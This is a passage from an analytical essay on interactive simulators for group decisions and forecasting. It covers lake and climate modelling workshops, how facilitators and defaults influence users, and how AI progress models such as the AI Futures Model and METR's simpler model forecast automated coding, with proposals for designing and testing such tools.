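In one workshop, overlaying the maps of different interest groups helped opposed parties reach a consensus. An overlay could help because two groups may believe they are fighting over a whole valley until the maps show that their claims overlap on only a few fields. Schroth suggests that the tools helped establish a shared picture of the problem.

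The study had no comparison group, and its analysis focused on key moments when the tools made a difference. This approach is better suited to finding out how a tool can help than how often it does. The tools did not help everywhere, and Schroth attributes the differences partly to the facilitator's work and the participants' commitment.

The New Zealand lake study comes closer to measuring whether people understand the other side. Otinpong and colleagues built ElleVis, a simulator in which users choose when to open the lake and see what happens to birds, fish and farms. Fourteen people from organisations with an interest in the lake used it, one at a time, and took a test before and after. Their average score rose from 22.5 to 34.5, on a scale from −22 to 44.

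Gains varied widely around the average. Five participants were already experts on their own subject and learned little about anyone else's. In the published scores, these five gained 4 points on average, while the other nine gained about 16. The experts still had room to improve, since two other participants started with scores of 30 and 31, about as high as the best of the experts, and gained 12 points each.

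With 14 people and no comparison group, this result is only suggestive. If it holds, it would be a problem for real workshops, since organisations tend to send their experts. The Otinpong study tested people individually, so it can't show whether the experts would have learned more from talking to a fisher in person than they did from the screen.

### A dispute about birds and pasture

Suppose a farmer and a birdwatcher disagree about whether to keep a lake higher in spring. Both accept the simulator's calculation that this would flood 300 more hectares of pasture, but they disagree about an assumption. The farmer expects the extra water to bring 100 more breeding pairs of a rare bird, and the birdwatcher expects 200.

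They also differ over a value. The farmer thinks each extra pair is worth flooding 1 hectare, and the birdwatcher thinks it is worth 4. All of these numbers are invented. For each person, the net benefit of the higher level, measured in hectares, is

net benefit = v × b − 300

where b is the number of extra pairs and v is the number of hectares that the person would give up for each pair. The table combines each estimate with each value:

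| | 100 extra pairs (farmer's estimate) | 200 extra pairs (birdwatcher's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hectare per pair (farmer's value) | −200 | −100 |
| 4 hectares per pair (birdwatcher's value) | +100 | +500 |

The farmer opposes the higher level under either estimate, and the birdwatcher supports it under either. They could pay for a bird survey, accept its results and still disagree. They disagree about values, but they might have spent the whole evening arguing about birds because the simulator has a slider for them.

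Whether a survey would end the dispute depends on the numbers. If the farmer would give up 2 hectares per pair instead of 1, the farmer's net benefit is −100 with 100 pairs and +100 with 200. A survey would then end the dispute if it found 200 pairs, but not if it found 100.

A facilitator can find this out without the formula by asking each person how many extra pairs would justify the flooding. In the first version, the farmer says 300 and the birdwatcher says 75. Since both expect between 100 and 200 pairs, neither has much reason to think a survey would change anyone's mind. In the second version, the farmer says 150, which is within that range, so the survey is worth paying for.

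A shared model can help people find where they disagree, but in this example they also rely heavily on a question that isn't part of the simulator.

The method also needs honest answers. A farmer who sees that the decision depends on how many birds there are has a reason to insist on a low number. Some values don't fit the formula. Someone who believes people have no right to control the lake's level, for example, isn't naming a number of hectares per pair. The group can still use the model to see that this objection has nothing to do with birds, but can't use it to measure how far apart the two sides are.

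In at least one real case, a simulator seems to have reconciled two people's views. Shields describes a 1994 report by Bakken and colleagues in which two participants understood an organisation's workings differently. A management simulator gave them a framework for discussing the difference, they reconciled their views, and one of them changed an incentive policy. The case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether an ordinary conversation would have worked as well.

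### The facilitator's influence

Facilitators decide which variables to merge, which arrows to draw and which scenario to run next, so they can guide a group towards a conclusion without stating an opinion.

In the tourism workshop in Schroth's study, for example, the facilitator used the tool's spatial analysis to raise the subject of more balanced strategies. The English abstract describes this as opening up the discussion. The German abstract says more bluntly that the facilitator successfully used the tool to steer the discussion in a more sustainable direction, and that the effect was visible in the later results. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a facilitator can widen a discussion by raising a neglected option and then narrow it by repeatedly returning to that option.

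In the first magazine experiment, students whose facilitator had moderate experience were more satisfied, and found their discussion more participatory, than students whose facilitator had little. But the comparison is between two facilitators and three, so the difference may reflect their personalities as much as their experience.

Without a facilitator, someone else usually takes the lead and influences the group instead. In the magazine groups without a facilitator, the chair was also playing the company's president and had a position to defend. Shields notes that high-status members can dominate a group, and that a neutral outsider may be needed to make sure everyone is heard.

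The evidence on whether facilitation helps people learn is mixed. According to Shields, a 1975 study by Wolfe found that business students gained knowledge from a simulation only when a teacher guided them. But in Shields's own experiment with 58 airline employees, groups without a facilitator improved more on most measures. In one task, participants rated how strongly six controls affected an organisation, and Shields measured how far their ratings were from an expert's. The average distance fell from 4.22 to 3.22 without a facilitator, but only from 2.49 to 2.32 with one.

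The groups with a facilitator had started much closer to the expert, so they had less room to improve. Employees had also chosen which session to attend, so the groups may have differed from the beginning. And the facilitators followed a script, so this was a weak test of what a skilled facilitator can do.

But other people can read scripts and check them for bias. This matters for a tool as widely used as En-ROADS. According to Kapmeier and colleagues, over 940 trained ambassadors have reached more than 354,000 people with it. Shared training can make good questions routine in their sessions, but it can just as easily spread bias.

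### Deference to the model

A group may also accept a conclusion because it came from a computer. Rouwette, Vennix and Felling use dual-process theories of persuasion to explain how group model building changes minds. In these theories, people are sometimes persuaded by the content of an argument and sometimes by a cue, such as how expert the speaker seems. A simulator can persuade in both ways, because a participant can follow the reason why a flooded pasture lowers farm income or can be swayed by how impressive the graph looks.

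Not everyone in the lake study deferred to the tool, ElleVis. Nine of the 14 participants thought it gave an accurate picture of the lake. The rest, particularly those from government, were unsure, and some wanted more data on birds or said that the tool left out their own interest. People seem to have judged the tool partly by what they already knew, which is reassuring mainly for subjects that participants know well.

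Realistic pictures might make deference more likely. In a survey by Schroth, people with little experience of maps ranked photographic realism very highly, while experienced map users preferred more abstract images. Preferring realistic images isn't the same as trusting them, but the people most attracted to them are also the least able to check a virtual landscape.

Shields, drawing on the system dynamics researcher John Morecroft, recommends that facilitators present a simulation as a source of opinions that people can and should challenge. The advice is sensible, but people can hear it and still defer to the simulation. Researchers could test for this by planting an error in a simulator, such as a reversed sign that makes flooding increase farm income, and counting how many groups object. They could then see whether groups that built the model themselves catch the error more often than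 groups that received it finished.

### Values presented as facts

ElleVis summarises each plan for the lake in a table, with a row for each interest and a column for each month. A cell is green when the water level is good for that interest, amber when it is tolerable and red when it is unacceptable.

The simulator calculates the water level, but whether a flooded field is "tolerable" is partly a judgement about how much farmers should have to put up with. The designers made that judgement when they set the boundary between amber and red. The layout also affects how people weigh the interests. Someone who compares two plans by counting the red cells gives every row the same importance, probably without deciding to.

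Technical arguments can then replace arguments about values. A farmer who thinks the table treats farming unfairly might question the rainfall data, because the simulator represents rainfall but not fairness. The group could spend an hour improving the data without addressing the farmer's actual complaint.

The evaluations from 1996 suggest that modelling doesn't always turn arguments about priorities into technical questions with one answer. Participants came to agree more about the problem, but not about what to do. This evidence is indirect, however, because those groups built their own diagrams and didn't see colours chosen by a designer.

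Letting users set the boundaries is one way to expose the judgement. The farmer and the birdwatcher could each choose the water level at which farming turns from amber to red, then compare their tables for the same plan. Wherever one table is red and the other is amber, the difference comes only from their judgement, because the water level is the same in both.

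## Interactive models of AI progress

Nearly every control in interactive models of AI progress sets an assumption, such as how fast AI systems are improving or how much they already help the engineers who build them. Users have almost no policies to choose, unlike users of the lake simulator, who decide when to open the lake. The main result is a date by which AI could do the work of AI researchers.

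### Davidson's model and GATE

In 2023, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a model of how quickly AI might transform the economy. The research group Epoch AI coded it and put it on a website. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a "playground" where users can enter their own parameters and see the results in graphs and tables. The site also summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters, and a second set of runs with more aggressive guesses about the computing power needed to automate every productive task.

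Davidson estimated the computing power needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, using comparisons with the human brain. Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, research speeds up, and better software gets more out of each computer. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) estimates the required computing power in the same way and predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

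Compute and software have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data and the same equations, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier than the 2040 date someone might have taken from the playground in 2023.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The same research group had published *AI 2027* that April, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The model's original version uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on coding tasks, then estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with, for example, 80 percent reliability. This length is the system's time horizon. The model extends the trend in time horizons to the length at which the modellers judge that AI could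 do all of a company's coding.

AI also speeds up the research that improves AI, so the model includes a feedback loop:

1. A company's training compute, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, gives its effective compute, the model's main measure of capability.
2. As effective compute grows, AI does a larger share of the coding.
3. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, until it runs short of compute for them.
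4. The experiments teach more if whoever chooses them has good research taste, the skill of picking research directions and learning from results.
5. The results improve the software, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

The model calculates when AI passes several milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers. Later milestones are an AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

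The speed of the later milestones depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last, even without more compute. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence arriving a few months after the Superhuman AI Researcher to the acceleration fizzling out until companies add more compute.

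Users can change all of this to some extent. Five sliders beneath the main graphs on the home page control the inputs that AI Futures Project says most influence the results. An advanced section contains the rest, including checkboxes that switch off parts of the model.

### The setting that moves the date most

In the original version, the date of the Automated Coder depended mainly on three inputs: how long the time horizon currently takes to double, how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether later doublings get easier. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecasters whose settings the site offered, both put the current doubling time at 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo's median for the required horizon was 3 years of work and Lifland's was 125 years.

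The formula from the earlier doubling example shows how these inputs interact. Suppose the horizon is one hour today, and count a year as 2,000 working hours:

| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 months | 38 months |
| 3 years | 69 months | 40 months |
| 125 years | 99 months | 47 months |

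Raising the required horizon from 3 to 125 years delays the forecast by two and a half years if every doubling takes equally long, but by only about six months if doublings get shorter. A user who changes only the required horizon could therefore conclude that it matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the setting for doubling times.

The full model is just as sensitive to the third input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports that changing this input alone could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. On the original site, raising the input to 0.99, where doublings hardly get easier, delayed the milestone to January 2040. Keeping the input at its original value and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months had almost the same effect. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave 2029, or 2034 if doublings never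 got easier.

The AI Futures Project argues that doublings will get shorter because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and a trend with equal doublings never reaches infinity. A physicist objected in the comments that no human can do a 200-year task, so an AI with a horizon of 10 years or so would already be superhuman. The objection seems right in that an Automated Coder could arrive at a finite horizon, but it doesn't show that the doublings before then will all take equally long. Neither side can settle the matter with the measurements so far, which cover tasks of hours rather than years.

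### From time horizons to coding uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved away from time horizons for these reasons. Since August, the model on the site has relied on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In their simplest version, the number of months until the Automated Coder is

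months = D × log<sub>2</sub>((U<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (U<sub>now</sub> − 1))

where D is the doubling time in months, U<sub>now</sub> is the present uplift and U<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at which an Automated Coder has arrived. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months, 2 and 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The first row below gives the result with these settings, and each of the others changes one of them to another value that Lifland and colleagues mention:

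| Setting changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of a METR estimate | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from adjusted staff surveys | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder at an uplift of 32, from the full model | 25 | September 2028 |

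The two estimates of present uplift lead to dates 20 months apart, a bigger difference than the other changes make. Better measurements could settle this disagreement because it is about the present. Both estimates have known weaknesses. METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

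### Eight parameters instead of 33

The METR model, which the researcher Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours and published in February 2026, keeps the idea of a feedback loop but has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Its main equation gives the growth of software efficiency S:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining task, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labour and compute helps, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve.

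A second equation turns capability into automation:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))<sup>v</sup>)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly the share rises from there. Under Kwa's range for v, raising the share from 50 to 73 percent takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

In early 2026, Kwa put annual growth at fivefold for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. By a rough calculation, if AI could already do half the tasks and this pace never changed, automation would reach 99 percent in 2.7 years at the fast end of the range for v and in 7.5 years at the slow end. In the full model, automation speeds up research and compute growth later slows. In METR's sensitivity analysis, v and β still affect the date most, while the division of credit between labour and compute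 matters little because both grow quickly.

The model's median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is 2032 (late 2032 in the note's summary, mid-2032 further down). Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates every task and that doublings don't get easier. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the automation curve approaches 105 percent by default, so it passes 100 percent at some level of capability. Kwa calls the 105 percent figure "somewhat arbitrary". Kwa's simpler model also can't be used to calculate how fast progress would be after full automation, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill.

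Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, which suggests that most of the 33 parameters aren't needed to get a date in the early 2030s. But Kwa based the simpler model on the larger one and set its parameters using educated guesses, other models and conversations with people in the field, so the two models could agree and both be wrong.

### What no slider reaches

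The AI Futures Model site has a slider for whether doublings get easier, so users can at least partly answer that structural question for themselves. Other structural choices have no such control. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, or grow the wider economy that pays for chips, though GATE does include feedback from the wider economy. The AI Futures Model also assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

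Its developers correct for these gaps by hand. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings put the median date of the Automated Coder in late 2030. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. In the other direction, Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent, mostly because the model leaves out chips and the economy. Publishing these adjustments is close to what Thompson and Smith recommend, since it shows readers how far an expert trusts the model. But a visitor who looked only at the model's output would have missed the correction of about a year and a half to the Automated Coder date.

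Users also can't correct a mistake that nobody has noticed. The model behind *AI 2027* contained an unnoticed assumption that software would not get harder to improve, and it ignored the compute that experiments need. Fixing these and other problems helped to push back the forecast date for automated coding by three to five years, and the AI Futures Project reports that improvements in modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. In August 2026 the team found that the model also left out the time it takes to train a new AI system with better software, so companies benefited from the software at once. Including the training time somewhat slowed the predicted progress after the Automated Coder.

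The forecasts also depend on an assumption about politics. The AI Futures Project admits that until August its forecasters had not agreed whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, such as government limits on AI development. Now all the dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. A user who expects strict regulation should therefore expect later dates, but would have to simulate the regulation by lowering the growth of compute. The growth of compute would then be an assumption used as a lever, like population growth in En-ROADS.

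### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The forecasters' own medians, which include their corrections to the model, moved a long way in less than a year:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

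The last row is for a more advanced milestone, so the change since August is larger than it looks.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change mostly by faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, after METR revised its measurements and new AI systems continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from 3 years to 1 because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a constant 4 months per doubling, that judgement alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

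The August dates changed less, and the uncertainty around the medians was large. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070. Brendan Halstead's first published forecast had a median of January 2029.

Three ways of extrapolating, from time horizons, uplift and the revenue of AI companies, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date in August, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. I

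would not have given this much weight.

The same person guessed the parameters for all three methods, and all three ran through the same model. The team says its members may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the model's forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

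The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

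A user who had tried only settings the authors found plausible would almost never have seen this future, though one surprise doesn't prove that a model is bad. The team looked for the cause in both the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion.

The November post also calls for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development. But during 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median date for AGI about three years later, which weakened the case for urgency. This counts against a simple version of the suspicion a sceptic might have, that the forecasters choose dates to suit their politics.

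### An old default in the news

When the AI Futures Model came out, its website showed results with Lifland's settings and labeled them as his. But several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, treated the results as Kokotajlo's view, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team then changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

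The mistake persisted after the default was no longer in use. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. In fact, his median was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and December 2030 in January 2026. The 2034 figure probably comes from the default that the newspapers misread. By October, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in November 2027.

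The journalists misattributed a number rather than adjusting too little from it, so this isn't anchoring in the strict sense. But it shows that a default can spread to people who never use the sliders, and that changing it on the website doesn't reach them.

A user who still relied on the original default would expect automated coding in about 2030. The forecasters now expect a more advanced milestone roughly three years earlier. Someone who read *AI 2027*, took its title as a prediction and ignored every later update would, by luck rather than good calibration, be closer to the current forecasts than someone who carefully used the website in January.

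### What users have written

Most evidence about users comes from comments under the project's posts. Nobody seems to have published a study that surveyed people before and after they used one of these models. People who comment are unusually interested, so the comments can show what kinds of reaction occur but not how common they are.

Complexity is a frequent complaint. A partner in a European venture fund wrote to the AI Futures Project that well-educated friends gave up immediately because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms. Kwa, who does this kind of modelling professionally, also found the model very complex and responded by building a simpler one, which few users can do.

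A revision that moved the date for automated coding from 2027 to 2031 made one reader trust the project less and another trust it more. The first wrote that such a large change "makes me lose some trust in your forecasting capabilities". The second, a physician, praised the team for changing its conclusions when the model improved, and compared the result to a good model of medical risk, "useful decision-support, not an oracle". Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust it. But the first reader could adjust every setting and still lost some trust, so control doesn't always make up for a large revision.

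Other readers used the comments to make points they couldn't express with the sliders. One pointed out that METR had tested AI systems with fairly basic tools, and suggested that better tools would let an AI with a shorter time horizon do the same work. The person who replied agreed that it would be reasonable to lower the required horizon a little. A user can make that change with a slider, but the next person to see the setting won't know why it was changed.

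A few readers reported that the project changed their minds. One wrote that *AI 2027* first made them take AI safety seriously, and another that it changed their picture of the world. Both were referring to the narrative scenario, not the interactive model.

### Two forecasters who share a model

Lifland and Kokotajlo built the AI Futures Model together, have access to much the same evidence, and know what every slider does. Their forecasts still haven't converged, which suggests that using a shared model isn't enough to bring people's forecasts together.

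The two medians for the Automated Coder didn't converge for most of 2026. They were a little over two years apart in December, about two years apart in April and 26 months apart in August. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that the forecasts for later milestones had not drawn closer either. One of the forecasters agreed that this was "somewhat concerning", and another wrote that they should discuss it more among themselves.

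The model helped show where they disagreed, but not who was right. Anyone can see that one of them thought an Automated Coder needed a time horizon of 3 years and the other 125 years, and can calculate how much that difference changes the result. This is a kind of meta-consensus, since they agree about which question divides them.

Their forecasts converged in November, when both put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They name METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing as the biggest single influence, which is evidence about the world rather than a result of the model. The agreement is only partial, because a 35 percent chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 could lead to different plans than a 65 percent chance.

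Disagreements with outsiders are more fundamental. Voss cites a survey from March 2025 in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Progress since then may have changed many of their minds, but someone who still held that view couldn't express it well with sliders that set how fast current trends continue. They could lengthen the doubling time until AGI arrives in 2080, but that would describe a slow version of a process they think won't work at all.

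### What carries over from climate tools

The Swiss experiment with electricity scenarios is probably relevant to the AI Futures Model. People who used 13 sliders on their own answered fewer questions correctly than people who were given four pictures, and did not notice that they had done worse. The AI Futures Model has more parameters, and its ideas are less familiar than solar panels and dams. Showing only five sliders at first should help, although users still have to understand what those five mean.

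Starting positions may influence users of interactive models of AI progress even more than they influenced users of my2050. In my2050, they affected what people submitted about nuclear power, a subject on which many had an opinion. Hardly anyone has an opinion about how quickly AI's research taste improves, so most users will probably leave that setting unchanged. Some of this deference is sensible, because the forecasters know more about it than most visitors. But the website could have opened with either Lifland's settings or Kokotajlo's, and a visitor has no good way to know which forecaster to trust more.

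It is harder to say whether these models change attitudes, as the climate workshops seem to. World Climate participants negotiated in teams for hours and saw maps of flooded cities. People usually use an AI forecasting model alone in a browser, which is closer to the German experiment, where eight minutes with En-ROADS had no measurable effect on concern. Still, a predicted date a year or two away might alarm people more than a predicted temperature in 2100.

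Lessons about policy will mostly not carry over to these models, because they let users adjust so few policies. En-ROADS users learn that, in the model, a carbon price does more than planting trees. Users of the AI Futures Model may learn which assumptions make the Automated Coder arrive sooner, but they learn little about what a government should do.

The clearest advantage of AI progress models over climate tools is faster feedback. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their scenario ten months after publishing it and found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July the figure was about 75 percent. A user of these models could likewise record a forecast of coding uplift and check it the next quarter.

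This feedback is fast but imprecise. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's main methods gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, and taking the median gave 84 percent. METR's November estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3. Anyone whose forecast fell in that range could think they had been right.

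## How to design and test a forecasting simulator

Kapmeier and colleagues recommend three design principles, which the developers of En-ROADS follow: a rigorous, well-documented model; an interface that guides users towards discoveries and lets them inspect the assumptions; and facilitated sessions in which people test their expectations. These principles come from practice with more than 472,000 participants rather than from experiments comparing designs.

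None of the three principles is about starting positions. The third also does little for someone who uses an AI forecasting model alone in a browser, so the interface has to do some of what a facilitator would do.

### Ask for an estimate first

Suppose a site opens by asking how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Visitors see the published estimates, which range from 1.2 to 4 times as fast, only after they enter their own.

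The chart experiments by Kim and colleagues give this rule some support, since people often remembered data better after predicting them. We have less reason to think the rule protects people from a default. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an independent assessment, saw an AI's, and then gave a final answer. On average, the final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own assessment and 0.44 to the AI's, so the experts still moved a long way toward the AI's assessment after committing to their own.

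They may have been right to move toward the AI's forecast. Under the earlier rule for reasonable deference, giving the AI a weight of 0.44 is about right if its typical error is 13 percent larger than the expert's. People seemed to give the AI more weight under time pressure, which is a reason not to rush users.

Users can still benefit from a good default if the simulator asks for their own forecast before showing it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), people answered before and after seeing advice, and their accuracy rose in all four datasets.

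The main drawback of asking users to guess first is the extra effort. People who started my2050 from zero took longer than those who started from a finished scenario, and some visitors to an AI site will leave when asked a question they can't answer. A "no idea" button that loads the forecasters' value would keep some of them. People may also become attached to a first guess they made in five seconds.

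### Show fewer controls

Users are unlikely to type 33 estimates, so the designer has to choose a few inputs. In *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), 138 people moved sliders to make a computer-generated face match a target. Each person tried several numbers of sliders, from 1 to 10. Each additional slider raised the number of moves by an estimated 19 percent and added about 22 seconds. With more sliders, people also matched the face less accurately and felt more frustrated. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders.

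That limit may be too strict for a forecasting model, because the face sliders had no labels. But the people using them could see how far they were from the target, which a forecaster can't do.

A sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input moves the result, can help the designer choose which inputs to show prominently. *Tables or Sankey Diagrams?* (2026) describes it as a way to manage models with many parameters. In the analysis of METR's AI model, two of the eight inputs stood out. The others can go in an advanced section, but someone who disagrees about one of them may never find it there.

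Designers can also delay updates to the graphs. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes software for probing machine-learning models. An early version linked some controls directly to a live picture of the data, but users found the constant changes confusing, so the developers removed the link. A forecasting site could have a "Run" button that works only after the user has predicted the result. This would make exploration slower and probably less fun.

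Typing a forecast may be better than dragging a slider. *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2025) reports six studies in which people who dragged a slider gave answers closer to the scale's starting point than people who clicked a button. Dragging draws attention to each option along the way. The effect is small, according to Stanford GSB, and the studies compared sliders with buttons, not typed numbers. Typed answers would probably also cluster at round numbers, as slider answers did when Maineri and colleagues displayed the slider's value.

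### Vary the starting positions

If a simulator randomly starts half its visitors at a low value and half at a high one, anchoring still affects each visitor, who may finish too close to where they began. But the errors partly cancel in the average, and the site's owner can measure how large they are. Random starting positions are therefore more useful to a ministry that collects people's scenarios than to a person who wants a good forecast.

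The my2050 experiment supports this rule well, because the version people received clearly changed what they submitted. Demski and colleagues recommend using several contrasting scenarios to find out which preferences stay the same across all of them. The more detailed calculator behind my2050 already offered example pathways from the government and other organisations.

A random value has larger drawbacks for an AI model. It discards what the forecasters know. Two friends who open the same page will see different dates, and a journalist may report one of them as the site's prediction. Showing Lifland's and Kokotajlo's settings side by side, labeled by name, avoids most of these problems. It could still make the two futures seem further apart than they are, as opposite scenarios did in the experiments by Goodwin and colleagues.

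### Offer rival models and many runs

A second model lets users see how much the answer depends on the model's structure. The two are easiest to compare if one control feeds both. In METR's simpler model, the uplift from AI is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Uplifts of 1.2, 2 and 4 therefore mean that AI has automated 17, 50 and 75 percent of the tasks. A site could ask users for the uplift once and convert it to f, though the conversion would be rough because coding is only part of AI research.

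The support for this rule comes from arithmetic, such as the doubling example in which a hidden assumption mattered more than the slider, and not from experiments with users. People might average the two dates as if they were independent, even though METR based its model on the other model.

The rival model also has to represent a real disagreement. Kwa, who built METR's model, thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. A sceptic who expects a wall gains nothing from choosing between two models that both leave it out. A third model could follow Kwa's description of a wall, in which growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful things to spend money on.

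Showing many runs instead of one line can reduce false precision. METR plots 40 runs with randomly drawn inputs, but that many can still miss an unlikely outcome. A hundred would be less likely to miss one, though harder to read. Adding runs will not reveal a mistake in the equations, and the evidence that people learn from simulated outcomes is mixed.

### Mark the guesses and keep a record

A number on a slider looks the same whether it came from an educated guess, as most of METR's did, or from a large study. A label could give the number's source, its range, and the evidence that would settle it. For example, Kwa's range for the input that sets how slowly capability turns into automation is 1.5 to 4.2, while a colleague, David Rein, prefers 2.1 to 4.2. Repeated studies of how much AI speeds up engineers would narrow the range.

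Labels are easy to add, but they may not change much. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants predicted apartment prices with help from a model. They were no more likely to follow a clear model with a few features than a black-box model with many. Simulator users might likewise read that an input is a guess and rely on it anyway. A "data" label can also mislead, since both the 1.2 and the 4 come from data.

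Keeping a record of forecasts is more likely to improve calibration, because it gives people regular feedback. The site would save each visitor's forecast with the date, the settings and the version of the model, then email the visitor when the answer is known. Without the version, nobody could tell later whether a bad forecast came from the visitor's inputs or from equations that the developers have since replaced. This requires user accounts, storage of personal data, and staff to write the questions and determine the answers.

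### A trial with four groups

Usability tests can't show whether any of this improves forecasts. *WhatIf* (2026) reports a respectable usability score of 70.7 out of 100 for an interactive policy simulation, and participants particularly valued exploring together. But people can enjoy a tool without learning from it. Most of the studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed measured learning within minutes or hours, and all eight that measured decision quality took place in a laboratory.

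A trial of an AI forecasting simulator could randomly assign people to four groups, each with 20 minutes to study the same question:

- The default group uses the simulator with its controls already set.
- The own-estimate group enters its estimates first. The controls then open at those values, with the forecasters' values marked beside them.
- The static group watches a recording of the runs that one member of the default group made.
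- The text group reads the same runs as sentences, each giving the inputs and the resulting date.

Pairing people in this way avoids the hand-picked examples that complicated the Swiss experiment.

Before assigning the groups, the researchers can give everyone some unrelated forecasting questions. Asking everyone to estimate the inputs instead would turn the default group into a second own-estimate group. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* also collected people's first estimates for all twelve apartments before introducing the model, so that the version they were about to see could not affect those estimates.

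Within the default group, the control for present coding speed would start at either 1.2 or 4 times normal, chosen at random (a gain of 20 or 300 percent). After closing the simulator, people would type their own estimate of the gain, so they couldn't answer just by leaving the control where it started.

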